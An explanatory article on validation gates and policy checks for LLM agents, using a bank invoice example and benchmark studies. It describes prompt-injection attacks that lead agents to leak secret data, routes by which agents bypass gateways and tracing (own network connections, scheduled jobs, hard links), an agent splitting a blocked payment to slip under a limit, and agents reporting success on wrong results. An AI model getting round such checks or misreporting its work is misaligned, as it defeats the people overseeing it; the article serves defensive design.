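# Validation gates, uncertainty thresholds and policy-compliance checks for LLM agents

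## What is a gate, and where does it sit in an LLM agent?

A large language model (LLM) agent is a system in which a language model pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, such as a database query, an email account or a payment service. A gate checks each action or piece of text the agent proposes before it takes effect, and either allows it, blocks it or escalates it to a person. Organisations add gates because agents now do work that someone has to answer for. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) cites a KPMG survey in which 75% of leaders at large enterprises named security, compliance and auditability as the most critical requirements for deploying agents.

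### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. Ordinary software around the model, which engineers call the harness, turns it into an agent. The harness sends the model the task, the history so far and a list of available tools. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request that names one tool and fills in its arguments. The harness executes the call, adds the result to the history and sends everything back to the model, which proposes the next call. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer instead of a tool call.

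The sequence of calls is not fixed in advance, so the same agent may take different steps on different runs of the same task. Kaptein and colleagues have seen runs ranging from a handful of steps to thousands. In their example, an agent reads a database and then sends an email to an outside address. Each step is harmless alone, but together they may leak confidential data. Testing before deployment cannot cover every such sequence, so some checking has to happen while the agent runs.

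Suppose a bank uses an agent to handle supplier invoices, and an invoice for €8,400 arrives by email. The agent reads it, looks up the purchase order and the supplier's record, and proposes a tool call to pay €8,400 to a specified account. The bank doesn't let the agent pay more than €10,000 on one invoice. It also runs a sanctions check on the payee. Under the Basel core principles for banking supervision, published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), banks should monitor transactions for people and entities under United Nations sanctions. Finally, a matching component compares the invoice with the order and reports a confidence of 0.93 that they match. The amount is under the limit and the payee isn't on a sanctions list, so whether the payment goes out depends on the confidence the bank requires. At a threshold of 0.90 it goes out, but at 0.95 the case goes to a person.

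### Where gates sit

A gate on the input screens the email before the model reads it. It is mainly meant to catch prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in a document so that the agent takes it for an instruction. A gate before the tool call checks the proposed payment, including its amount, payee and account. A gate on the final output checks what the agent has written. This suits a draft filing or a letter to a customer, but it comes too late to stop a payment.

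The remaining position is human approval, where execution stops until a person confirms. *Beyond Autonomy* (2026) describes a framework for running enterprise agents in which the halted task enters a stored "pending approval" state. This state survives a system restart, so a crash cannot release the payment. Kaptein and colleagues do not count human approval as a control in its own right, because another gate has to determine which cases go to a person and what that person sees.

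For actions, the check before the tool call matters most, because by then the proposal is concrete and nothing has happened yet. *Agentao* (2026), a design for an agent harness, writes this check as a function:

D : T × A × Σ × P → {allow, prompt, deny}

Here T is the set of tools, A their possible arguments, Σ the current state of the run and P the policy in force. "Prompt" means asking a person. Σ is easy to leave out, but without it a gate will miss some violations. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a policy checker for agents that use tools, distinguishes whether an action is permitted from whether it is well formed, and notes that permission may depend on earlier actions. For example, a request to pay €8,400 can have every field right and still break the rules because the bank paid the same invoice yesterday, and a gate that examines only the request will pass it.

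A gate is also limited to checking what reaches it. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, list 15 paths by which an agent's action can take effect and identify which ones a control can check from each of several positions. A gateway, which checks network traffic between the agent and its tools, receives the whole request, including the amount and the payee. But an agent that can run code may bypass the gateway by opening its own network connection, unless the deployment blocks those, or by scheduling a job that runs later. A monitor in the kernel, the core of the operating system, records nearly everything the agent's processes do, but without the content, so it would show that a process contacted the payment server but not how much money moved. Five of the 15 paths bypass every position except the kernel.

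Much of this comes from analysis, since the test runs covered only four of the paths. The bank should probably give the agent few ways to act. If the agent can move money only through one payment tool, one gate in front of that tool provides most of the protection needed, but an agent with a command line needs much more.

### Three kinds of gate

Gates differ in what information they need before they can give a verdict.

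| Gate | What it needs | On the €8,400 invoice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule gate | A fixed rule and the facts it mentions | Is the amount at most €10,000? |
| Uncertainty gate | A confidence score and a threshold | Is 0.93 high enough? |
| Compliance module | Written law or policy, and a way to apply it to the case | Does sanctions law forbid paying this supplier? |

A rule gate gives the same verdict for the same inputs, however the agent arrived at the payment. An uncertainty gate needs no policy, but its score must be calibrated, meaning that stated confidence matches how often the system is right. If invoices that score 0.93 match their orders only 70% of the time, the threshold gives very little protection. A compliance module applies the written policy through formal rules, a model judge (a language model that decides whether an action complies), or both.

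The boundaries blur in practice, as the sanctions check shows. A rule can compare the payee's name with a list. But if the supplier spells its name differently from the entry on the list, or a listed person owns part of the company, a person or a model has to interpret the law. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) proposes fixed rules for explicit restrictions, a language model for ambiguous cases, and human sign-off where the risk is high or the confidence low. According to *Tether* (2026), which presents a policy engine for command-line agents, many production systems already use a model judge to review commands before they run.

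### Why not just tell the model the rules?

A simple alternative to a gate is to write a rule such as "never pay more than €10,000" into the agent's prompt. *Think Before You Act* (2026) develops this idea. Before each call to the model, a component collects the rules that apply to that agent and places them, with the reasons for them, at the start of the prompt, so that the model can consider them before it acts. This surely helps, but the model has to interpret the rule and then obey it, and if it fails at either, nothing stops the payment. In the terms of Kaptein and colleagues, a prompt lowers the probability of a violation but does not enforce the rule.

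Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, tested an agent with and without a rule gate. The agent, running on GPT-4.1-mini, had to summarise a document and email the summary. The document contained planted instructions, disguised as a mandatory compliance audit, to send secret merger plans to an outside address. With only a prompt against leaking data, the agent sent the plans in all five trials. With a rule gate, it never sent them under any of the three gate configurations tested, and it still completed a harmless version of the task every time.

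Five trials on a small model from 2025 are weak evidence of how often a current frontier model would fall for the same trick. The rule gate would work the same way with a frontier model, though, because its verdict does not depend on the model recognising the attack.

Model judges only partly fit this contrast. A judge sits outside the agent, and the harness can treat its rejection as binding, as with any gate. But the verdict comes from a model interpreting text, so an attacker who can fool the agent may also be able to fool the judge.

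### Older ideas

Gates predate language models. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, described a *reference monitor*, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, run every time, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. A commercial operating system of the time, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, was too large to meet the last requirement. A model judge with billions of parameters is far too large as well, which is a decent argument for using rule gates for whatever rules can express.

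Network engineers later separated making a decision from carrying it out. *A Framework for Policy-based Admission Control* (Yavatkar, Pendarakis and Guerin, 2000) describes a policy enforcement point that receives a request and passes it to a policy decision point, which applies the policy and returns a decision for the enforcement point to carry out. The enforcement point must consult the decision point even when a request carries no policy information, so that nobody can bypass the policy by leaving that information out. The term *policy decision point* has since spread from network traffic to access control in general. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as a mechanism that compares a request for a resource with the policy for that resource. In the bank, a separate rule engine decides whether a payment is allowed, and the software around the payment tool enforces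 that decision. The compliance department can then change the €10,000 limit without changing the agent, especially if it writes its policies in a formal language that software can evaluate.

The idea of a second approver comes from banking. The Basel principles from the BIS list segregation of duties, cross-checking, dual control of assets and double signatures under the "four-eyes principle". They also recommend that banks separate the function that commits the bank from the one that pays out its funds. In computer security, the same idea is called separation of privilege. The blog Shostack + Friends (2005) quotes Saltzer and Schroeder's classic 1975 statement that with two keys in separate hands, as for a safe-deposit box, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to get in. The protection depends on the keys being independent. If the bank's agent and its model judge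 are copies of one model, and both work from the same forged invoice, the protection is closer to that of a single key.

### Two errors, and coverage

A gate can stop a permitted action, which is a false block, or let a forbidden one through, which is a missed violation. Suppose the bank's agent proposes 1,000 payments, of which policy forbids 40, and the gate sorts them as follows (the figures are invented):

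| | Allowed | Escalated | Blocked | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permitted payments | 846 | 94 | 20 | 960 |
| Forbidden payments | 4 | 6 | 30 | 40 |

The gate made 20 false blocks, about 2% of the permitted payments, and missed four violations, 10% of the forbidden payments. Coverage is the share of cases the agent completes without escalation. Here it is 850 out of 1,000, or 85%, assuming that every allowed payment goes through. (Toyoda and colleagues use "coverage" differently, for the action paths that a control checks.) Selective risk, the error rate among those 850 cases, is about 0.5% if the missed violations are the only errors.

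So the same gate lets through 10% of forbidden payments and has an error rate of 0.5%. The error rate is low because forbidden payments are rare and make up few of the payments the gate allows, and vendors will prefer to quote that figure.

A gate can avoid missed violations by blocking every action, or avoid false blocks by allowing every action. It can avoid both errors by escalating everything, but then its coverage is zero and a person does all the work. The useful measure of a gate is how much it increases one error to reduce the other. Palumbo and colleagues also tested their rule gate on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks on agents. Adding the gate cut the share of successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%. The share of ordinary tasks the agent finished when not under attack also fell, from 83.7% to 62.5%, a relative drop of about a quarter. Task completion is only a rough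 proxy for false blocks, since one wrong block can make a task of many steps fail.

### Auditable and trustworthy are separate claims

An agent's decision is auditable if someone can later reconstruct from an audit record what the agent proposed, which rules applied, what the gates returned and who approved it. The agent is trustworthy if its decisions are right often enough to rely on. Cheng and colleagues separate the two in their framework, which treats transparency and accountability as distinct pillars from trustworthiness. They illustrate the framework with an email agent but do not evaluate it. An agent that paid every invoice correctly but stored no records would be reliable, but no auditor could show that it was. An unreliable agent with a complete record is more worrying, because the record looks reassuring.

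A common fraud is to send a genuine-looking invoice with the thief's account number on it. *Trident* (2026), a security design for agents, blocks these invoices with a gate that requires the account number to come from a trusted vendor record, never from the text of an email. The gate would not catch the fraud if the thief had broken into the vendor record and changed the number there. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a language for agent permissions, describes a similar case in which a compromised directory returns the wrong address even though the monitor correctly follows its lookup rule. It adds that a monitor cannot enforce a requirement that is missing from the policy.

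The €8,400 payment passes every check at the bank: the amount is under the limit, the payee's name is on no sanctions list, the account matches the vendor record, and the score of 0.93 is above the 0.90 threshold. The payment still goes to the thief, and an auditor could replay each check from the record and find that every gate had worked as designed.

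## How do rule gates block forbidden actions, and how well?

The bank's €10,000 limit is a rule gate, and it takes one line to write. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, define a gate of this kind as a function of the tool's name, the arguments of the call and the current state:

g(tool, args, state) → {allow, reject}

The state is whatever records the gate can read, such as the list of invoices the bank has already paid. The function calls no model and changes no records. Written this way, the payment limit is:

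limit(tool, args, state) = reject if tool = pay and args.amount > 10,000; otherwise allow

For the €8,400 invoice it returns "allow". The limit ignores the state, but the rule against paying an invoice twice needs it:

repeat(tool, args, state) = reject if tool = pay and args.invoice is in state.paid; otherwise allow

When a gate rejects a call, the harness never executes it. The agent receives the reason for the rejection instead of the tool's result, and can then try something else.

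It matters who can write to the state. *NOMOS* (2026), a system for turning written policies into gates, takes its facts only from the results of real tool calls and from what the user typed. If the agent says that a manager approved a payment, the payment does not count as approved until the approvals system confirms it.

A rule gate can be as small as a single rule. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) describes one that sat in front of an agent's tools and rejected every write until a verification step had succeeded. None of the 467 writes was unauthorised, and the gate did not reduce the share of tasks the agent completed. It worked much better than dividing the task into phases and restricting the agent's actions in each one, which failed to control the agent.

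### Conflicts and missing data

A real policy has many rules. Reddy and colleagues run their gates in order and stop at the first rejection. Because each gate can only reject, the order affects which reason the agent receives but not whether the action is blocked.

Rules can conflict once some of them grant permission. Suppose one rule permits payments to approved suppliers, while another forbids payments to any account number that changed within the last week. A payment to an approved supplier with a new account number matches both. In Cedar, a policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), a matching "forbid" rule always overrides a "permit" rule, and an action that matches no rule is denied. The compliance department can therefore rely on a "forbid" rule without reading the others. In *Tether*, too, a denial overrides any permission, but each policy sets whether actions that match no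 rule are allowed or denied. A machine-checked proof shows that the order of the rules never changes a verdict and that adding a permissive rule never undoes a denial.

Missing data is harder to handle. Suppose a rule forbids payments to any supplier whose sanctions flag is set to true, and one supplier's record lacks that field. Cedar reports an error for the rule and skips it, so the payment goes out if some other rule permits it. Cedar's designers considered denying every request that causes an error, but decided against it because an application that runs well on 100 rules might suddenly deny everything when somebody adds a faulty 101st. Cedar returns the error along with its decision, so the bank's software could refuse the payment, but somebody would have to program it to do so.

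A gate fails open if it allows an action when it cannot reach a verdict, and fails closed if it blocks the action. Reddy and colleagues' gates fail open, so the call goes ahead if a gate's code crashes. That is reasonable in an experiment, where crashes would otherwise be counted as false blocks. A payment gate should probably fail closed, because a late payment does far less harm than a payment to a sanctioned company, and because an attacker could bypass a gate that fails open by crashing it. Failing open may be fine for a tool that only looks up purchase orders.

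The wording of a rule can determine whether it fails open or closed without anyone noticing. Palumbo and colleagues write their rules in Datalog, a logic language for querying databases, in which any fact the system cannot derive counts as false. Under that convention, "deny if the payee is on the sanctions list" fails open when the list does not load, while "deny unless the payee has passed sanctions screening" fails closed, though the two would look equivalent in a policy document. Palumbo and colleagues had to close a similar gap in their own policy. One rule checked every destination of an outgoing action, so an action with an empty destination field would have passed. They added a rule that denies such actions.

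### Rules over a history

Cedar evaluates each request on its own, but many of the limits a bank wants apply to sequences of requests. An agent that may pay up to €10,000 per invoice can still empty an account by paying enough invoices. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes Dogwood, an extension of Cedar that AWS released in August 2026. Dogwood rules can test whether an event happened within a time window, count how often it happened or with how many different values, and keep a running total. In an example from AWS, a rule permits a sale only if a matching approval came within the previous hour.

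"No network access after reading a sensitive file" is also a rule over a history, though it needs only one remembered fact:

no_network(tool, args, state) = reject if tool uses the network and state.read_sensitive = true; otherwise allow

The harness sets read_sensitive to true when the agent first opens a sensitive file, and never sets it back.

A rule that caps a running total can fail when an agent issues several tool calls at once. In an example that InfoQ takes from the AWS announcement, the cap is $5,000 and an agent requests three $2,000 transfers at the same time. If the rule counts only completed transfers, it allows all three, for a total of $6,000, because none has completed yet. Counting requested transfers instead would make the rule deny the third. A test that makes the transfers one after another would not reveal this difference.

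These rules require the engine to store events, and checking a request can take longer as the log grows. Cedar's tools for mathematically analysing a set of rules before use do not work on conditions about the past. The log also needs protection, because a forged approval or a wrong timestamp changes the decision. AWS describes the interpreter it released as suitable for exploring and testing the language, not for production.

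The order of events in the history can matter as much as the events themselves. Palumbo and colleagues built a gate for a coding agent that rejects any attempt to publish code unless a security scan has passed since the last edit. The bank needs the same rule for approvals, so that a manager's approval of a payment lapses if the account number changes afterward.

### Following the data

The no-network rule is crude because once the agent has opened one sensitive file, it cannot send anything, even a message unrelated to the file. FORGE, the gate that Palumbo and colleagues built, uses a graph to record what each action may depend on. Every message, tool call and tool result is a node, with arrows to the later events it may have influenced. Before an action takes effect, FORGE follows the arrows backwards from it and applies rules to everything it finds.

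Take the attack in which planted text tells an agent to email secret merger plans to an outsider. The agent has read an untrusted document and a secret file, and now proposes an email to an outside address. The rules are, in slightly simplified notation:

Tainted(e) if UntrustedInput(e)

Tainted(e) if e depends on e′ and Tainted(e′)

Deny(a) if ExternalSend(a) and Tainted(a) and HasSecret(a)

HasSecret spreads along the arrows the same way Tainted does. Because the second rule refers to itself, the label reaches the email no matter how many steps are in between, and FORGE blocks the email.

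Nobody can tell which parts of its prompt a model used, so FORGE draws an arrow from every message in the prompt to the model's reply. Within a single agent, the labels soon cover almost everything. Palumbo and colleagues measured how this affects task completion and attack success on AgentDojo. They compared two policies, each combined with a prompt that repeats the user's request. The first, from an earlier system called FIDES, forbids any consequential action once untrusted text has entered the agent's context. Under this policy, the agent finished 33.2% of ordinary tasks, and 0.6% of attacks succeeded. Their own policy also allows an action if its destination appears in the user's request or in a record the operator maintains. Under that policy, the agent finished 62.5% of tasks, and 0.9% of attacks succeeded.

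The agent completed nearly twice as many tasks, with almost the same security, when the rule checked where the destination came from rather than whether the agent had ever read anything suspicious. For the bank, this means tracing where the account number on each payment came from. Every invoice is an outside document, so a rule against acting after reading one would stop all the work.

FORGE only covers actions that pass through functions it has wrapped, so code that opens its own network connection bypasses FORGE, just as it would bypass a gateway.

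### Rules on observed side effects

An agent with a command line can do almost anything in one call, and the text of the call may not reveal what. For example, a command that runs a Python script could read any file on the machine. *Tether* therefore runs the command before deciding whether to allow its effects. The command runs on a temporary layer over the file system, so its changes don't reach the real files. *Tether* records the command's system calls (its requests to the operating system) and holds its network traffic at a proxy. It then translates the recorded calls into abstract actions such as "copy" and "upload" and checks them against the policy. If the policy allows every action, *Tether* applies the changes to the real files and releases the traffic. Otherwise, it discards both.

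In one example, an agent uploads a harmless status report, overwrites it with the company's confidential inventory, then uploads it again using an identical command. *Tether* allows the first upload and denies the second, because overwriting the report gave it the inventory's "sensitive" label.

On recorded runs from two benchmarks for coding agents, *Tether* blocked all 344 in-scope attacks. It also stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7%. In 50 of those, the agent had edited a protected file that the task did not mention, such as the system's list of users, and in seven it had contacted an undeclared host. A person might well want to review these 57 runs. The other 17 were clear mistakes, because a text search across the whole disk opens every file, including secret ones, and *Tether* has to treat them all as read. On the same runs, the model judge in Anthropic's coding agent Claude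 Code caught 91.6% of the attacks and stopped 9.7% of the harmless runs. When given *Tether*'s rules as text, the judge stopped only 3.5% of the harmless runs but caught slightly fewer attacks, 89.2%.

The 100% result covers only "in-scope" runs, which exclude any with a background process, a database query or anything else whose effects *Tether* cannot yet model. In 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other, rules about system calls cannot catch the attack because it can be detected only by reading the content, as when an agent writes malicious code into a file it is allowed to edit. The team also refined its policy by running drafts on traces from the benchmarks, so a new policy tested on new attacks would probably do worse than 100%.

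A gate with a sound policy can still fail if its tracing misses what the agent does. *Tether* tested an early version of its system against an attacking model, and 40% of the attacks succeeded. Some exploited gaps in the tracing, for example by using hard links, which give one file a second name. After three rounds of fixes, no attacks succeeded on ten tasks.

### Checking a plan first

All these gates judge an action when the agent proposes it, which may be halfway through a job. An agent might cancel a customer's old flight and only then discover that policy forbids the new booking. In *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes a plan before it calls any tool. The plan is a kind of flowchart, with tool calls as steps and conditions at the branches. An automated verifier then checks that every call has valid inputs, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every path through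 it obeys the policy.

One example is a plan to cancel a reservation. It looks up the booking, checks whether the customer made it within the last 24 hours, and cancels if so. The policy also requires a check that no flight on the booking has already departed, but the plan omits this check. The verifier rejects the plan, the model repairs it, and the cycle repeats up to eight times. Some plans still fail, and an agent may deviate from a good plan, so a monitor also checks each tool call during the run.

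Soteria committed no violations across 207 tasks and four models, mostly because of its monitor. On airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, an agent with an unverified plan committed 13 violations. Verification and a library of pre-checked plan fragments reduced this to 12, and adding the monitor reduced it to zero. With Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 27, 22 and zero. The zero is less impressive than it looks because the monitor enforces the same formal rules that He and colleagues used to count violations, and they corrected some of those rules while auditing the results.

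The plan helps the agent finish the job after a block by showing which steps remain. With Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria completed 88.0% of airline tasks without a violation, against 56.0% for the best alternative. The alternatives may have been unusually weak, though. On the same benchmark's retail tasks, He and colleagues found that Opus 4.6 completed 53.5% with no guardrail, including tasks with violations. Palumbo and colleagues measured the older Opus 4.5 at 88.4% with no gate. The set-ups differ, and He and colleagues ran their models at low reasoning effort, so the plan might help much less with a stronger baseline. Planning also raised the cost of an airline task with Opus 4.6 from about $0.32 to $0.80.

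### Four gates at an airline

The most detailed evidence on simple rule gates comes from Reddy and colleagues. They used the airline part of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer under a written policy. The airline's tools check only that a call is well formed. The cancellation tool, for instance, confirms that a reservation exists and then cancels it, even if the policy forbids this. At the end, the benchmark compares the final database with the correct result.

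Without gates, GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, succeeded in 74 of 250 runs (50 tasks, five runs each), or 29.6%. In 78% of the failures, the database ended up wrong although no tool had returned an error. Reddy and colleagues call these failures silent. The agent may report success, and the operator gets no signal to run the task again.

They then put four gates in front of the tools. Success rose to 105 of 250 runs, or 42.0%, a gain of 12.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 21.2). Because five runs per task is few, they repeated the experiment with 15 new runs of each task, and success rose by almost the same amount, from 30.8% to 43.1%. Consistency, measured as the estimated chance that the agent gets a task right five times out of five, rose even more, from 8.0% to 26.0%.

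Most of the 12.4-point gain in success came from the 26 tasks where a gate blocked something. Success rose by 19.2 points on those tasks, which accounts for about 10 points of the overall gain. On the other 24 tasks it rose by 5.0 points, which could easily be chance.

The gates differed widely in precision, the share of a gate's blocks that are correct. Reddy and colleagues counted a block as correct if the benchmark's reference solution also avoided the blocked call.

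| Gate | What it rejects | Blocks | Correct | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancellation eligibility | Cancellations that the fare, timing, insurance or flown flights rule out | 161 | 161 | 100% |
| Read before write | Changes to a record the agent has not read | 90 | 70 | 78% |
| Baggage allowance | Wrongly priced free bags, and removal of bags | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| Passenger count | Any change in the number of passengers | 9 | 9 | 100% |

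The cancellation gate accounted for nearly all of the benefit. Of the five gates in the audit, including one left out of the final four, it was the only one whose removal lowered the success rate. It also worked in a task where the customer lies to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. The agent handled this task correctly in all 16 runs with gates and in at most one of 16 without them, because the cancellation gate checks the booking record rather than the customer's claims.

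The baggage gate blocked 40 changes that the correct solution makes. A rule gate gives the same verdict whenever it gets the same input, so it will block these changes every time. Without an audit of each gate, the overall gain would have hidden these errors.

Reddy and colleagues also looked for settings where gates should not help. In the retail part of τ²-bench, the tools already refuse many forbidden calls, so a gate mostly duplicates them. With the gate, successful runs on eight retail tasks fell from 40 to 37 out of 64. The drop is within the range of chance, and they attribute most of it to a bug that blocked corrected retries. On BFCL, a tool-calling benchmark where bad calls mostly return errors, their gate never fired in 200 cases. So if the bank can build a rule into the payment tool, it doesn't need a separate gate for that rule.

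The results have other limits. The team wrote and tested its gates on the same 50 tasks, and the repeat was a new set of runs on those tasks. The team did not test whether stating the rules more forcefully in the prompt would have worked as well, or separate the effect of the block from that of the message explaining it. On eight tasks chosen for being rich in violations, the gain was 30.0 points instead of 12.4, so a vendor's demonstration on selected examples may overstate how much a gate helps.

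The evidence is thinner for a stronger model. The same gates raised GPT-5.2 from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points, and nobody repeated the experiment. Results on three tasks got worse because of the gates. Palumbo and colleagues provide some independent support, having run FORGE on the same airline domain with a much longer list of rules. GPT-5.2 rose from 63.0% to 77.5% and Claude Opus 4.5 from 78.5% to 86.0%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which had the best score without a gate, slipped from 82.5% to 81.0%. In the retail domain, the average gain across the three models was about one point, as one would expect if the tools there already enforce much of the policy.

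All of these models are older than the best ones available in late 2026. A newer model will probably break the airline's policy less often, leaving fewer failures for a gate to fix. The Gemini result may be an early sign of this. The reason to use a gate would then be to stop rare violations, and success rates on 50 tasks provide little evidence about rare events.

Success rates can also miss violations. In 17 retail runs without a gate, agents looked up product data before the customer had logged in, which the policy forbids. The benchmark gave 13 of these runs full marks because the database ended up correct.

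### Why most blocks may be wrong

Suppose the bank's agents make 10,000 tool calls, of which 1% violate policy. A gate catches 95% of the violations and wrongly stops 5% of the permitted calls. Both figures sound good. There are 100 violations, and the gate blocks 95 of them. There are 9,900 permitted calls, and it blocks 495 of those. The share of blocks that are correct is:

95 / (95 + 495) ≈ 16%

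If p is the share of calls that are violations, c is the share of violations the gate catches and f is the share of permitted calls it blocks, the gate's precision is pc / (pc + (1 − p)f). When p is small, precision depends mainly on f. Catching every violation would raise precision only to 17%, while cutting f from 5% to 0.5% would raise it to 66%.

*Tether* notes that its blocks would also be correct less often if attacks were rarer. In its test, almost one run in five was an attack, and 82% of blocks were correct. If one run in a hundred were an attack and the error rates stayed the same, about 18% of blocks would be correct.

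The chance of a false block also grows with the number of permitted calls in a task. If an agent makes 20 permitted calls and each has an independent 5% chance of being wrongly blocked, the chance of at least one false block is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

A gate can achieve a precision higher than 16%, as the cancellation gate did. An exact rule checked against reliable records, such as the €10,000 limit, makes false blocks only when the rule or the records contain errors. False blocks come mainly from rules that have to approximate something, such as which files a program used. The bank can check every payment against its exact rules, but it should keep the approximate ones for a few tools where violations are common or expensive enough to justify the false blocks.

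### What a gate cannot do

A gate can stop a violation only if someone has encoded the rule and the available state shows whether an action breaks it. A gate cannot enforce "Do not pay for unsatisfactory work" if the bank's database does not record whether the work was satisfactory. Reddy and colleagues' method excludes rules that need legal interpretation or human judgment. FORGE lets a rule call a language model to decide such a condition, so the verdict depends on the model's judgment even though the rest of the rule is fixed. In one deployment, a model decided whether a reply to someone's manager revealed why that person was unavailable. Even a decidable rule may be left out or change meaning when someone translates the written policy into code.

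Gates are also bad at enforcing actions that an agent must take. For example, Soteria's test set includes a rule that after writing a file, an agent must read it back to confirm the result. A gate can reject a call, but it can't catch an agent that never makes the second call. Soteria therefore checks that the plan includes the step and looks for unfinished duties when the task ends. A bank that requires the agent to enter every payment in the ledger would need a similar check at the end of each run.

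The outcome also depends on what the agent does after a block. On one airline task, GPT-4o-mini repeatedly hit the same rejection from Reddy and colleagues' gates and failed all five runs. Newer models recover better. FORGE blocked at least one call in 68 of 600 airline runs, and the agents still completed 52 of those 68 runs.

Telling agents how to get a blocked action approved seems to help them finish the task. In a system that studies drug side effects, Palumbo and colleagues required approval before any agent could query the US drug regulator's label database. Their gate, FORGE, blocked 40 queries across 15 runs, each time with a message naming the tool that grants approval. The agents then obtained approval, and all 15 runs reached the right answer. Average running time rose from 59 to 67 seconds.

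But a helpful message can also show an agent how to get around a rule. If the bank's gate rejects a €12,000 invoice with the reason "over €10,000", the agent may propose two payments of €6,000 to finish the job, and the per-call limit will allow both. The bank needs a running total for each invoice and a limit on how many times the agent can retry. In *Think Before You Act*, when the gate flags a call for the second time, the agent receives feedback to stop calling the tool and reply to the user.

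## How are laws and policies turned into checks?

The bank's €10,000 limit is easy to encode because the policy is a number and the payment tool has a field for the amount. Most laws don't come in that form, so someone has to work out what the text requires and which of the bank's records show whether a payment complies. Some terms will have no matching record.

### From a provision to a rule

The sanctions check on the €8,400 invoice is based on laws such as Council Regulation (EU) No 269/2014, which the EU adopted in response to Russia's actions against Ukraine. Article 2(2) forbids making funds available, "directly or indirectly, to or for the benefit of" the people and organisations listed in Annex I.

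The first step is to identify the provision's duty, its condition and any exceptions. In Article 2(2), the duty is not to pay, and the condition is that the money would reach a listed party, directly or indirectly. The exceptions are in other articles. Under Article 4, for example, a national authority may authorise a payment for a listed person's basic needs or reasonable legal fees. A check based on Article 2(2) alone would block even authorised payments.

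Next, each term needs a data field. "Listed in Annex I" can become a yes/no field, payee_listed, which the bank's screening software fills in by comparing names. "Indirectly" is harder to convert. Under guidance from the Council of the EU, paying a company generally counts as indirectly paying a listed person who owns half or more of it or controls it by other means. Ownership can become a number, listed_share, if the bank buys ownership data. Control has no obvious field, since it may rest on a side agreement or a family tie. The authorisation can be another yes/no field, but its value should come from the authority's decision, not the supplier's email.

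The rule can then go into a policy language. In Cedar it might read:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
when   { context.payee_listed || context.listed_share >= 50 }
unless { context.authorised };
```

The symbol || means "or". This rule leaves out control and the regulation's other exceptions, so the bank would need further rules or a person to cover them.

Tests should focus on edge cases: a company 49% owned by a listed person, one exactly 50% owned, a listed payee whose authorisation expired yesterday, and a supplier with no ownership data. The last case matters because Cedar skips any rule that needs a missing field. Ideally, a lawyer writes the expected answers before anyone runs the tests. Otherwise the tests only confirm that the code matches the programmer's reading of the law.

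Finally, the rule needs a version number and dates. The EU often amends Annex I, so the list should be data that the bank can update without changing the rule. Changes to the law itself may be published long before they apply. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes a rule engine for agents that records both the publication date and the date a change applies. One of its examples is an EU regulation of July 2026 that postponed parts of the AI Act. For the uses in that act's Annex III, the new date is 2 December 2027, so a check that went live on publication would enforce duties more than a year early. The paper also recommends running a set of saved cases through each new version before it goes live, to see which verdicts change. Keeping the old versions lets an auditor replay a past decision under the rules in force at the time.

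### Letting a model do the translation

All this is slow when a policy has dozens of rules. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) had language models do it. Their test policy governs an agent that reads and writes medical records. Hong and colleagues had drafted its 88 rules with a model's help for an earlier study and had coded 23 of them by hand.

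The process is a loop between a generator and two critics:

1. A program reads the definitions of the agent's tools and derives a schema, which lists the possible actions and the type of each field.
2. The generator, Gemini 3 Pro, reads the schema, the agent's instructions and the written policy, and writes Cedar rules.
3. A "hard critic", built from Cedar's own tools, checks the syntax, looks for fields that aren't in the schema, and flags rules that conflict or have no effect.
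4. A "soft critic" compares the rules with the policy text. It consists of two calls to a smaller model, one to judge the rules and one to check that judgment.
5. The generator revises the rules in response to the criticism, and the loop repeats.

Only step 4 checks what the rules mean, and it relies on a model's judgment. The published rules show how much meaning can be lost in the process.

| Policy | Check in the code | What gets through |
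| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrieve only what is needed | Reject queries for more than 50 records | A query for 50 irrelevant records |
| Use patient data only for patient care | The "purpose" field must read "patient care" | Any query, if the agent fills in those words |
| Confirm an allergy review before prescribing | An earlier user message must match a pattern of words such as "checked" or "none" | A message that uses those words about something else |

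Mondl and colleagues chose the limit of 50 themselves, because legitimate queries in their data were rarely for more than 10 records. They left out several parts of the policy, such as a rule against pasting full records verbatim, because checking them would require judging the agent's wording.

Some rules blocked too much. An early one rejected every order marked "stat" (urgent), although the policy allows urgent orders when the user asks for them. The team replaced it with a rule that checks for such a request. Another rule, which they copied from the benchmark's server code and not from the policy, rejects any order whose priority is something other than "stat". Together, the two rules let a routine order through only if the priority field is missing. A search for logical contradictions would not find this problem, because an urgent order that the user asked for satisfies both rules.

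To test the rules, Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs of the agent. Among runs in which the agent tried to write to a record, the rules blocked all 99 in which it was under attack, but also 253 of 259 on ordinary tasks. The paper treats the high block rates as a sign that the generated rules cover more of the policy than the 23 hand-coded ones. However, it doesn't count false blocks, and rules that block 98% of these ordinary runs barely distinguish them from attacks. The two rules that fired most often both require the user to confirm before any write. An agent facing a live gate could have asked for that confirmation, but a replay can't show whether it would have.

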